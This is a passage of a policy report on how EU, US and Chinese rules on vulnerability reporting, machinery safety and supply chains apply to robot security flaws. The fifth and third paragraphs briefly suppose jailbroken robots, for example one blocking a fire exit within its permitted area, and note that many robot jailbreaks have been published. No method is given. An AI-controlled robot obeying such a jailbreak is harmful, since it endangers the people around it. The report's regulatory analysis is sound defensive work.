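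The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the online reporting platform was working by mid-September.

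Twenty-four hours is quick for a company, but an outbreak can spread widely in that time. Mirai infected 65,000 devices on its first day. Many makers may also struggle to meet the deadline. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State says in The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU’s new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026) that many lack an accurate list of the software in their own products.

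ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) limits the reporting duty to severe incidents and flaws that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting. A researcher testing a flaw on two vacuums at home, as in the Shark case, would probably not trigger the duty, and neither would a jailbreak in a laboratory. If a criminal used a jailbreak on customers' robots, the maker would have a much weaker case for not reporting it.

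The Act's main product requirements apply from December 2027. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and, where appropriate, install security updates automatically unless the owner opts out. They must also support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if shorter (Hannes Snellman, *Obligations of Economic Operators*). Robots sold before December 2027 can lack these protections, and sales may grow rapidly that year.

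The EU's Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, applies from January 2027. It covers physical safety, from emergency stops to the risk of trapping someone inside a machine, and includes machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Perlo and colleagues quote its rule that such a machine must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". That would forbid a delivery robot from leaving its ward, but a jailbroken robot could block a fire exit within its permitted area. The Regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Researchers have now published so many robot jailbreaks that a maker would struggle to argue that one was unforeseeable.

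American measures on humanoids focus on where the robots come from. Besides the recent restrictions on radio authorisation, some politicians want the government to designate Unitree a supply-chain risk, according to Recorded Future. These measures could reduce a foreign government's access to robots in the United States, but they would not stop an American maker from giving every robot the same password. The Jeep recall shows that US regulators can treat poor security as a safety defect in a car, but Perlo and colleagues found it unclear which agency would oversee other kinds of autonomous machine.

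China's humanoid standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Chinese officials have also announced rules for over-the-air updates to autonomous vehicles, because a maker could use an update to conceal a defect. Perlo and colleagues expect China to produce some of the most comprehensive rules for robots. One Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, goes further than Europe's by requiring makers of network products to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. For a flaw like UniPwn, those two days would have begun when the researchers first contacted Unitree, about four months before they told the public.
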